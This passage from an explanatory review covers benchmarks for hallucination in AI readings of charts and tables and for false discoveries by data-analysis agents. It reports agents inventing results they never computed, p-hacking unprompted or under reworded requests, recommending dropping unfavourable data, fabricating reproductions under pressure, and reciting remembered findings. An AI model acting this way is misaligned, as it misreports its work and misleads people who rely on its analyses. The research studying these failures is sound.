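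A trained blind model scored 44.7% on VSI-Bench but 32.0% on a revised version with some questions filtered out. The filtering also widened the gap between scores with and without images more than removing the same share of questions at random did. But on MMMU, the same method worked no better than random removal. Comparing a filter with random removal is a useful check that the filter does more than shrink the benchmark.

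The easiest improvement is to publish scores both with and without images. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, models lost 34 to 61 points without the images, which is good evidence that those questions require them. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, also tests models with the image but without the question, to find out how much the answer options reveal. The score without images limits how much a model can gain from them, so a model that scores 67% without images can gain at most 33 points. A fair comparison therefore needs both scores, as well as the chance rate and the share of questions that the model declined to answer without the image.

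Even a large gain doesn't establish the fourth premise, that the ability extends to other images. The gain varied widely between the domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, so a result in one domain is weak evidence about another. A model can also use the image but rely on the wrong feature. A drainage tube visible on a chest X-ray suggests a collapsed lung, so a model could give the right diagnosis without recognising the collapse. Testing it on two X-rays that show the same tube, only one of which also shows a collapsed lung, would reveal whether it can recognise the collapse.

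## Wrong and invented content in readings of charts and tables

Statements about charts and tables are often easier to check than descriptions of photographs or X-rays, because the input contains definite numbers and labels. Suppose a table lists the visitors to two museums, in thousands:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Museum | 40 | 46 | 52 |
| Tram Museum | 30 | 27 | 21 |

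A line chart shows the same figures, with one line per museum, a gridline every 10,000 visitors and no printed values. A model that reads either of them can make several kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "The Harbour Museum had 56,000 visitors in 2025." | 52,000 |
| Wrong label | "The Tram Museum had 52,000 visitors in 2025." | 52,000 is the Harbour Museum's figure |
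| Wrong direction | "Visits to the Tram Museum rose every year." | They fell every year |
| Invented category | "The Science Museum had 35,000 visitors in 2025." | No Science Museum |
| Invented explanation | "Visits to the Tram Museum fell because it raised its prices." | Nothing about prices |

Wrong values, labels and directions are misperceptions, because the chart or table contains the number or line that the model misreports. Invented categories and explanations correspond to nothing in the data. A model can even invent a whole table. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewing a model's answers to questions about research papers found a reference to table 19 in a paper with only four tables.

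A value read from a chart can be more approximate than one read from a table. If a point on the line chart is at 52,000, "about 51,000" is a fair reading, but 56,000 is not. A model that reports 52,413 is close to the right value but has invented the last three digits, which appear in neither the chart nor the table.

### Matching sentences to records

Much of the early work on measuring such errors concerned systems that turn database records into text. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman et al., 2017) tested systems that wrote reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Its dataset, RotoWire, pairs the tables for about 4,900 games with reports written by journalists.

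To check a report, they used a program that extracts its facts:

1. The program finds the names of players, teams and cities in each sentence, and the numbers.
2. For each pair of a name and a number, a trained model predicts how they are related, for example that the number is the player's points, or that they are unrelated.
3. The program looks up each extracted fact in the table.

The training needs no human labels. If a name and a number in a sentence from a journalist's report match a record in the table, the program treats that sentence as expressing the record.

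In the museum example, the method would extract two facts from "The Harbour Museum had 52,000 visitors in 2025, up from 44,000 in 2024". Only the first is in the table, so the sentence has a precision of 50%. *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) describes both this measure, called relation generation, and content selection, which compares the facts in the output with those the journalist mentioned. A report can therefore score well on relation generation and badly on content selection if it accurately lists statistics that the journalist left out.

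The extractor was over 90% accurate on RotoWire but found only about 60% of the relations that the tables supported, so a correct report could lose points and many wrong numbers could go unnoticed. The method also can't detect claims that don't have the form of a record. "Because it raised its prices" contains no number to look up, so it doesn't affect the score. Houston's invented winning streak would probably be missed for a similar reason. Three years later, *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) still found very few attempts to make systems on this task more faithful to the data.

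### When the human text adds facts of its own

A simpler way to score machine-written text is to count the words and phrases it shares with a text that a person wrote about the same table, as the standard scores BLEU and ROUGE do. Using the human text as the ideal is a mistake if its writer added facts that aren't in the table. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found such additions in 62% of the human texts in WikiBio, a collection of short biographies paired with tables.

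One table gives the dates, birthplace (Seattle) and occupation of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The human-written text adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which isn't in the table. Dhingra and colleagues compared three possible machine texts that differ only in their endings, and scored them with BLEU, ROUGE and their own measure, PARENT.

| End of the machine text | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
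|---|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the text with the invented band first, and ROUGE ranks the text with the correct birthplace last. PARENT ranks the texts correctly because it uses the table as well as the human-written text.

Each phrase *g* in the machine text earns a credit of 1 if it also occurs in the human text. Otherwise it earns *w*(*g*), an estimate of how likely the table is to support it. In the simplest version, *w*(*g*) is the share of the phrase's words that occur in the table. The two main parts of the score are

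precision = (sum of the credits) / (number of phrases in the machine text)

recall = (sum of *w*(*g*) over human phrases that the machine text repeats) / (sum of *w*(*g*) over all human phrases).

The weights in the recall formula remove whatever the human writer added, so a system is not penalized for leaving it out. The full measure uses phrases of one to four words, adds a second kind of recall that measures how much of the table the text covers, and combines everything into one score.

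The museum table shows the effect in an example that counts only the important single words. Suppose a journalist wrote that the Tram Museum had 21,000 visitors in 2025 after a flood. The important words are "Tram", "21", "2025" and "flood", and the table does not mention a flood. One system writes that the museum had 21,000 visitors in 2025 after a fire. Another gives the same figure and correctly adds that there were 27,000 in 2024.

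| | Words | Plain precision | PARENT precision | Plain recall | PARENT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fire | Tram, 21, 2025, fire | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Correct addition | Tram, 21, 2025, 27, 2024 | 3/5 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |

Plain overlap favours the text with the fire, while PARENT favours the text with the correct addition.

PARENT can still miss a wrong label. In "The Harbour Museum had 21,000 visitors in 2025", every important word occurs somewhere in the table, so precision is 100%. PARENT also gives full credit for anything in the human text, on the assumption that a system would hardly ever produce the same unsupported addition independently. That assumption was reasonable for the small systems of 2019. But a current language model may well have been trained on text about Dahlquist, and if it wrote "Silkworm" from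 memory, PARENT would give credit for a claim that the table doesn't support.

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT against human judgements of text from 16 models for 1,100 tables. It agreed with people better than the existing overlap scores. It did about as well as fact extraction, which is harder to set up for varied tables (their extractor had an F1 of only 35.1%). They told the judges to penalise any information that was not in the table, even if it was true, which may be one reason the judges preferred the best system's texts to the human-written ones.

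Later work relies even less on human reference texts. One example is Kasner and Dušek's 2024 study of open language models, first titled *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) evaluates a model's inferences from tables by running them as programs. For "visits to the Harbour Museum rose every year", such a program would test whether 40 < 46 < 52. This can catch a trend reported in the wrong direction, which word overlap mostly can't, but only if the sentence is correctly translated into a program.

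### Errors in chart captions

For charts, an early error study is *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (2023), which introduced a dataset called CHOCOLATE. It contains captions from vision-language models, language models and models fine-tuned for the task. Annotators compared each caption with its chart and marked the kinds of factual error it contained. The study calculates a separate rate for each kind:

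error rate = (sentences with a wrong mention of that kind) / (sentences with any mention of that kind).

Suppose a ten-sentence caption for the museum chart gives values in five sentences, one of them wrong, and describes trends in two, one of them wrong. The error rate is 20% for values and 50% for trends. Dividing by all ten sentences would give 10% for both and hide how much worse the model is at trends. However, the separate rates can't be added up to find how often a caption is wrong, because that depends on how much each caption mentions, as with photographs.

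Captions of difficult charts remained unreliable in 2026, as the errors in 41% of Gemini 3 Pro's chart captions in *DetailVerifyBench* showed.

### Questions that the chart can't answer

A model writing a caption can leave out anything it isn't sure of, but a question can push it towards something the chart doesn't show. In *ChartHal*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers, of which 823 had no valid answer. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions and answers, human annotators corrected or discarded them, and GPT-4o graded the replies.

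The benchmark combines each of four relations between question and chart with each of three question types (reading information off the chart, reasoning and open-ended analysis). The table shows an example of each relation, using the museum chart, and the percentage of replies that met the benchmark's criteria.

| Relation to the chart | Example | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
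|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | "How many people visited the Harbour Museum in 2025?" | 239 | 67.8 | 79.9 | 58.6 | 50.6 |
| Irrelevant | "How much rain fell in 2025?" | 269 | 23.1 | 8.2 | 36.8 | 65.1 |
| Missing | "How many people visited the Tram Museum in 2022?" | 344 | 30.8 | 16.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |
| Contradictory | "Visits to the Tram Museum rose every year. How many were there in 2025?" | 210 | 16.7 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 19.0 |
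| All | | 1,062 | 34.4 | 27.0 | 49.3 | 54.2 |

Most models did worst on questions with false premises, and six open models failed every contradictory question. Setting reasoning effort to high made little difference, raising GPT-5's overall score from 34.4% to 34.5% and slightly lowering GPT-5-mini's.

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model that answered every question by saying the chart doesn't support it would score up to 77%, higher than any model tested, but would be useless. Qwen2.5-VL-72B came first although it got only half of the normal questions right, and GPT-5-mini did much better on those. Their results imply that Qwen would be ahead only if more than about 40% of a user's questions had no valid answer. Few users ask such questions that often, but GPT-5-mini can easily mislead those who do.

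The criteria for ChartHal are also stricter than the definition of hallucination used here, so its scores don't measure invention alone. On an irrelevant question, a model has to refrain from answering, so it fails if it notes that the chart has no data on rainfall and then offers a figure from general knowledge. On a contradictory question, it has to point out the contradiction, so a reply that correctly reads 21,000 from the museum chart but ignores the false premise would fail. On normal questions, any misreading counts as a hallucination.

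Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models that they could decline to answer. They tested how giving this permission affected responses to the unanswerable questions in CharXiv, the chart benchmark that OpenAI used with the images removed. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B handled 1.4% of these questions correctly without an instruction on what to do if a question was unanswerable, and 76.0% with one. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 18.0% to 56.6%.

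They conclude that the instruction makes models too ready to abstain. Their test can't establish this by itself, because it has no answerable questions for a model to wrongly decline. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published individual results on CharXiv that do include wrongly declined questions. For example, one older model replied "Not Applicable" when asked how many labels were in a legend that had four. A user who wants fewer invented answers should probably still give the instruction and accept some unnecessary refusals.

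A model may also answer a normal question correctly because it is familiar with the chart or takes a shortcut. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) test for this by keeping the question and changing the data. They convert a chart into code that redraws it, check the copy against the original, alter the numbers and calculate the new answer. In the museum example, they might swap the two lines and ask again which museum had more visitors in 2025.

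Models often failed on an altered chart after answering the original correctly. Some of these failures would occur even if the models used no shortcut. A model with an independent 80% chance of reading any chart correctly would get a fifth of the altered charts wrong, even after succeeding on the originals. Failures were most common when the new chart required a different kind of visual reasoning, which suggests that difficulty plays a part as well as familiarity.

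### How well current models read charts

Recent models do well on ordinary charts. According to Surge AI, leading models score around 90% on the CharXiv benchmark, and several exceed 80% on ChartMuseum. Many of the remaining errors seem to be mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys.

Surge AI therefore built a harder test, Chartography, from 100 tasks written by professionals who use specialised charts in their work. A typical task is to read the median height of a four-year-old girl from a growth chart. The correct answer is 100.5 cm, and anything from 100 to 101 cm is accepted. Experts set the range for each task according to how precisely a person can read that chart. When Surge AI published its results, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%.

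Most of the failures Surge AI describes are misreadings. Models followed the right curve but read its peak two gridlines too low, or put a place in the band next to the correct one on a contour map. On a diagram showing flows as bands of different widths, every model found the widest band leading into a sector but missed three thinner ones. Often one misread value made the answer wrong, although the formula and the rest of the calculation were correct.

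Surge AI's account includes one case of invention, in a task about the layer of loose stone that protects the ground below a drainpipe. The flow in the question was below the range plotted on the chart. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in that case, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart, and one invented an unrelated formula. Extending the curve was a doubtful inference rather than pure invention, because the models based it on a real curve.

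The effect of tools is stronger evidence that misreading is the main problem. Anthropic ran Chartography on three models, first with the image alone and then with a cropping tool and a container in which the model could run programs on the image file. The September 2026 card gives these scores:

| Model | Image alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
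| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

For Fable 5.1, the failure rate fell from 57.4% to 13.8%, a reduction of about three quarters. The tools gave the model no new information about the data, so the picture must have contained what it needed for most of the tasks it had failed. With a program, a model can measure a chart instead of estimating. If the gridline for 50,000 visitors is at pixel row 100, the one for 60,000 at row 50 and the Harbour Museum's point at row 90, the value is

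50,000 + 10,000 × (100 − 90)/(100 − 50) = 52,000.

Tools also help with arithmetic and give the model more opportunities to check its work, so the reduction doesn't measure misreading alone. Chartography can't show how often models invent content in general, because its questions have specific answers that an expert can get from the chart. Models invent far more on ChartHal, where most questions have no answer. The balance between misreading and invention therefore depends largely on what users ask. When they ask sensible questions about a chart they have in front of them, misreading is probably much more common.

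Tools do not always help so much. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about dense professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. Much of that material is printed text and numbers, so there is less to measure. Some images remain difficult even with tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image tools for 161 tasks about scientific images, ran each task three times, and counted a task only if all three answers were correct. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%, the score expected from a model with an independent 86% chance of success on each run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task, so more tool calls don't necessarily lead to a better reading.

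### Computing from the data

Measuring pixels is unnecessary if the user can supply the numbers behind the chart. A program that opens the museum table gets exactly 52 for the Harbour Museum in 2025, which rules out errors from misreading the image.

Results on OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 difficult questions about old US Treasury bulletins, give some idea of the difference between reading documents as images and as extracted text. Databricks, which made the benchmark, gave Claude Fable 5 the documents as images and reported a score of 57.9%. Anthropic supplied extracted text and tools for running code, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 67.1%. The setups differed in other ways too, so the gap isn't due only to the form of the input. Fable 5.1 still got 31% of the questions wrong with extracted text. It had to find the right tables in a large collection before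 calculating anything.

Wrong labels take a new form when a model writes code. The model has to name columns, choose rows and specify how tables join, and it can invent any of these. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes this as the typical hallucination in database queries. It cites an analysis of 4,602 incorrect queries, in which errors about the database's structure caused over 80% of the failures to run. An invented column name usually makes a query fail with an error message, and the model can then correct itself.

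An invented condition is more dangerous because the program may run without an error. Suppose the file calls the Tram Museum "Tramway Museum", and the model's program selects the rows named "Tram Museum" and adds up their visitors. No row matches, and in a common Python data-analysis library the sum of no rows is 0. This 0 looks the same as a real total of zero, so the model may report that the museum had no visitors in 2025.

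Misunderstandings of the question or of the data's structure made up 36.1% of the errors on BIRD, one of the benchmarks in that analysis. Having another model review the code helps only partly, since the best language models detected such errors with about 75% accuracy on a collection of 2,018 expert-labelled examples. A user can catch some of these errors by asking the agent to print the rows it selected and the units of each column before it calculates.

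Models have nevertheless improved quickly at routine data analysis. Plotly, which sells data-analysis software, gave the same exam to models from the past two years. According to its *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, updated in November 2026, no model earned an A until July 2026, but four now pass all 43 items. A model that passes all 43 could still fail on several percent of similar tasks.

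Using code helps least with invented explanations. A model can use a program to find that visits to the Tram Museum fell from 30,000 to 21,000, and can report both numbers correctly. If it then adds that higher prices kept people away, that claim has no more support than if the model had only looked at the chart. The exact figures beside the claim may make readers more likely to believe it.

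## Patterns and insights the dataset does not support

When a user asks an agent what is interesting about a spreadsheet, the agent usually answers with insights, which are general statements such as "customers in the north spend more". An insight goes further than a figure copied from a table. It may cover customers who are not in the file or give the reason for a difference, so an agent can get every figure right and still report something the data do not support.

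Suppose a company has a file on 100 employees with 20 columns, including age, commuting distance and sick days in the past year. An agent that looks for patterns in it can fail in four ways:

- *Invented result.* The agent writes that a regression controlling for age confirmed a link between distance and sick days, but it never ran a regression. This resembles the invented output of models that have no tool to run.
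- *Finding in noise.* The agent correctly calculates a correlation of 0.25 between distance and sick days, and concludes that people who live further away take more sick days. In fact the two are unrelated and happen to line up in this file.
- *Assumed cause.* The correlation is real, but the agent adds that long commutes make people ill. The file contains no evidence about why the two go together.
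- *Outside knowledge.* The agent reports that the data show a winter peak in sick days. That may well be true, but the file has only yearly totals.

Invented results and claims from outside knowledge match nothing in the file or in the output of the agent's program. Patterns read into noise and assumed causes are harder to notice because they start from a correct number.

### Why correct arithmetic is not enough

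Rerunning the agent's program on the employee file will reproduce the report's figure of 0.25. The file supports the sentence "In these 100 rows, distance and sick days have a correlation of 0.25". But a manager will read the insight as a statement about employees in general, including next year's. Whether 100 rows support that broader claim depends on how easily chance could have produced the same correlation.

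Analysts usually express this as a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two columns were unrelated. For a correlation of 0.25 in 100 rows, the p-value is about 0.01. By convention, many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This threshold works reasonably well for a single comparison that the analyst chose in advance, but an agent looking for anything interesting makes many comparisons.

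Suppose all 20 columns are unrelated. They form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. An agent that tests every pair should expect 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 significant correlations, all due to chance. The strongest will typically have a p-value of about 0.004, which looks convincing on its own.

A correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/190 = 0.00026. With 100 rows, a correlation then has to reach about 0.36 instead of 0.20, and the chance that any of the 190 false correlations passes is at most 5%. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

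Both corrections also cause analyses to miss some real patterns. A real relationship with a correlation of 0.30 in the file would be statistically significant as a single planned comparison but not as one of 190.

A correction also requires knowing the number of comparisons. If the agent reports one pair with a p-value of 0.004 and leaves out the other 189, the reader has no reason to correct anything. Multiplying by 190 would turn 0.004 into 0.76, which provides no meaningful evidence of a correlation. This can happen without any intent to mislead, when the agent prints all the correlations, picks the most interesting one and writes a short summary.

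P-hacking is trying analyses until one is significant, then presenting it as if it were the only one. The analyses can test a single question in different ways, such as with and without outliers or for one age group at a time. The software package *p-hacking-skills*, built for research on the practice, includes a simulated dataset in which a policy has no effect, with 25,920 defensible ways to analyse it. Of these, 1,268 (4.9%) gave a p-value below 0.05, and the lowest was 0.001. When the program repeated the whole search on 200 versions of the data without an effect, it found a result at least as significant 63.7% of the time, so the p-value for the best analysis is about 0.64 after accounting for the search.

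An unsuitable method can produce a false finding even from a single comparison. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme points in a dataset but fitted a straight line anyway. Those points alone made the relationship look highly significant, while a test that used only the order of the values showed no significant relationship. The paper's benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 such tasks with real scientific data and checks the conclusion as well as the p-value.

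### Null datasets and planted patterns

With real data, nobody knows for certain which patterns are genuine. Testers therefore build null datasets, in which no real relationship exists. They can generate random numbers or shuffle each column of a real file separately. Shuffling the employee file would keep every age and sick-day count but pair them at random, which breaks any link between the two. An agent that then reports a relationship between age and sick days has made a false discovery.

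An agent that never reports anything would score perfectly on null datasets, which measure only the rate of false findings. Testers therefore also need datasets with planted patterns, to measure the share of those patterns that the agent detects.

People do badly on such tests too. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), people explored synthetic datasets with a visualisation tool and reported their insights. The researchers knew which relationships were real, so they could check each insight, and they found that more than 60% were false.

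Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, on eleven public datasets. Each dataset came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, it analysed the real data 100 times and a shuffled version 100 times. The researchers also made changes that shouldn't affect a careful analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or telling the agent that the answer was surely yes.

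They then applied two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to differ. They measured the overlap as

OVL = ∫ min(*f*_real(*x*), *f*_shuffled(*x*)) d*x*,

where *f* is the distribution of the agent's answers. An overlap of 0 means that the agent's answers on real data and on noise are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. The cutoff was 0.2.

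Five datasets passed both checks. Rewolinski and colleagues report that a "yes" is not well supported for the other six, but the agent's average answer was on the "no" side for five of these. The exception was a dataset on Californian schools, where the agent leaned towards yes (55.8 on average) but its answers overlapped too much with those on noise (0.28). Individual runs were much less reliable than the averages. On each of the eleven datasets, at least one run leaned towards yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have received a positive answer to any of the questions.

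Sometimes the agent found a strong relationship in the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues read these analyses and found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or p-hacked without being asked to, trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value.

To plant patterns of known strength, they predicted the outcome from the other columns and added random noise to the predictions. If *s* is the share of the variation that the pattern should explain, the noise needs a variance of

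Var(predictions) × (1 − *s*)/*s*.

When a pattern explains 10% of the variation, the noise has 9 times the variance of the predictions, and when it explains 1%, the noise has 99 times. The agent's answers became more positive as the planted pattern grew stronger, so the agent was responding to the data as well as to noise.

### Forecasts from random returns

The most informative null test of recent agents comes from finance. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to build a forecasting model and decide whether it would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. They could also conclude that nothing would. Each month's return followed

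*r*ₜ₊₁ = μ + β*x*ₜ + εₜ₊₁,

where *x* is one of the predictors and ε is noise. In the null samples β was 0, so no predictor was of any use. In others, Liu set β so that the predictor explained up to 1% of the variation in returns, a weak signal that would still matter to an investor.

The agents claimed they could beat the benchmark in 16–44% of the 110 null samples. An ordinary statistical test with Holm's correction gave a false alarm in 8% of the same samples. The null samples happened to contain more misleading predictors than usual, which probably raised all these rates somewhat. The prompt set no standard of evidence, so the agents were not breaking a rule.

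Liu then added one sentence to the prompt, instructing the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried. The table shows how often each agent claimed success with and without this rule. The signal in the last two columns explains 1% of the variation.

| Agent | No signal: without rule | With rule | Real signal: without rule | With rule |
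|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | not tested | 44% | not tested |
| Statistical test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

(Sol and Terra ran the null samples twice without the rule. Their rates in the first set of runs were 16% and 44%.)

Opus and Terra had higher detection rates than the test mostly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage over it, and Qwen3-32B did much worse. With the rule, Opus seems to have found a sensible balance between false alarms and missed signals, but Sol and Terra became so cautious that they missed most of the real signals.

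The share of an agent's findings that are false depends on how often datasets contain the real signal. If 100 of 1,000 datasets do, Opus without the rule would report a signal in 74 of those and in 306 of the other 900, so 81% of its findings would be false. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Datasets with a real signal | False findings without the rule | False findings with the rule |
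|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 38% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |

For the same reason, the agents' 16–44% and the 60% for people in Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment are not comparable. The first figure is the share of empty datasets in which an agent reported a finding, and the second is the share of reported insights that were false. The tasks also differed. The two studies show that both people and agents often report patterns in noise, but they don't show which group does so more.

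In a related experiment, Liu told the three commercial agents either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that forecasting was very unlikely to work. On the same data, Opus claimed success in 61% of samples after the encouraging sentence and 32% after the discouraging one. The gap was 40 percentage points for Sol and 53 for Terra. An employer who tells a model "we're fairly sure commuting matters" may therefore make it more likely to report that commuting matters, with a p-value, even if the data don't support it.

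False findings were less common when the agent had less freedom. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, simulated experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment with no effect. Eleven language models could refine the analysis over ten rounds, seeing the estimated effect each time, and then chose which version to report. They reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for the first analysis they proposed. One likely reason the increase was small is that the models could only adjust one planned comparison between two groups, while Liu's agents could choose among several predictors.

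### Do coding agents p-hack on request?

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by giving Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex the data from four published papers that had found no effect. They ran 640 sessions with different instructions. According to the summary in *p-hacking-skills*, both agents refused a plain request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. But both complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, with instructions to explore alternative approaches and report the most significant one. The agents wrote programs that tried many combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance.

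The agents' refusals evidently depended more on the wording of the request than on what the user wanted. Still, reporting the largest estimate from a search is legitimate if it is labeled as the largest one found. It becomes p-hacking when someone presents the estimate as an ordinary result, which the user can do later by leaving out how the agent found it. Both models are also several generations old, so newer ones may respond differently.

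The package's own search program, which uses no language model, took about a second or less to find a p-value below 0.05 on 33–97% of datasets without an effect, depending on the type of study. P-hacking used to be limited by the time an analyst needed to try hundreds of variants, but that limit has largely gone.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users requested this more or less openly, for example by asking whether the new version was significantly better in any seven-day period. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests. The paper does not report how often the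 agent recommended p-hacking.

Pressure to confirm a result can also lead an AI model to invent one. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex could reproduce published results from the original data and code. For some tasks the data or code was unavailable, and the right response was to report that. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code did so in 100% of cases and Codex in 90%. The rates fell to 70% and 60% when the prompt encouraged the agents to look for the specification closest to the published result. This drop is not visible in accuracy over all tasks, which did not fall for either agent and rose from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex.

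### Many analysts, one dataset

Two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same file without either making a mistake. In a well-known study, 29 human teams analyzed the same data to test for bias in referees' red cards, and 20 found significant evidence of it while 9 did not. The teams had made different reasonable choices, such as which other player characteristics to account for.

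Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with AI agents on three datasets: the referee data, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and survey data on television news and political views. Four models each analysed the data many times under five sets of instructions, for 4,946 runs in total. The instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. All the agents had to estimate the same quantity, so they could not disagree merely because they had measured different things.

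The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. That seems to conflict with Liu's result, where one sentence about earlier research moved the agents' conclusions by 29 to 53 points. The tasks may explain the discrepancy, because Liu's agents had to judge whether weak evidence was good enough, and expectations can more easily sway that kind of judgment. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also found that, in four fields, agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, and that they had tried different kinds of analysis.

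A model judge audited every run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented output or measuring the wrong quantity. It rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions and 57% of the runs with instructions that encouraged p-hacking. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between the instructions but didn't close it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and 26–48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, but models that judge image captions are known to be worse at spotting errors in text they wrote themselves, and the same could be true here.

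The runs that passed the audit still disagreed, sometimes even about the direction of the effect. Any one of those runs may be a defensible analysis, but the data don't support presenting it as the only possible answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed between runs even when the instructions, model and settings were identical.

The dataset does not clearly show that agents are less consistent than people. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with human teams that had tested the same hypothesis on the same data. The agents' estimates stayed within the human range and varied no more than the human ones. *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) repeated an experiment that had involved 164 human teams and found that the AI results were distributed differently from the human ones.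 On the referee question, 86% of the runs by Rewolinski and colleagues' agent leaned towards yes, compared with 76% of the human reports. In practice, agents make it easier to select a preferred result, because anyone can run an agent 29 times in an afternoon and keep the run they like best, while hiring 29 teams takes months.

### Facts from memory and write-ups that claim too much

An agent may recognise a dataset and report what it has learned about the data elsewhere. Bertran and colleagues found in their pilot runs that some agents recalled the published findings about referees instead of analysing the file. Others wrote confident reports but invented all the results. A recalled finding is especially hard to catch because it is probably correct and will match the literature if a reader checks.

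*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DDR-Bench, a benchmark that measured how often this happens in open-ended analysis. An agent receives a large database and an instruction such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048", but no question to answer. It explores the database, chooses when to stop, and then reports its insights. The three databases contain hospital records, readings from wearable devices and company accounts. A model judge decides how many of 2,058 facts the insights support. These facts come from material the agent doesn't see, such as doctors' notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with an average of 47.7%.

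In a sample of 1,850 insights, most models had no hallucinations, and the others had them in less than 5% of cases. The results on null datasets were much worse, but this benchmark measured something different. It counted an insight as a hallucination only if it was true and the agent could not have derived it from its work with the database. This definition covers outside knowledge but not the other three failures, so an agent could report chance correlations and imaginary causes without adding to the count.

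The main score doesn't count false insights either, because it is the share of the listed facts that the agent found. An agent that finds 10 of those facts and also reports 20 patterns in noise scores the same as one that reports only the 10 facts. CHAIR has the opposite problem, where captions can score better by saying less. The low rate may also not hold for famous datasets, because DDR-Bench reworded the column names to make its data harder to recognise.

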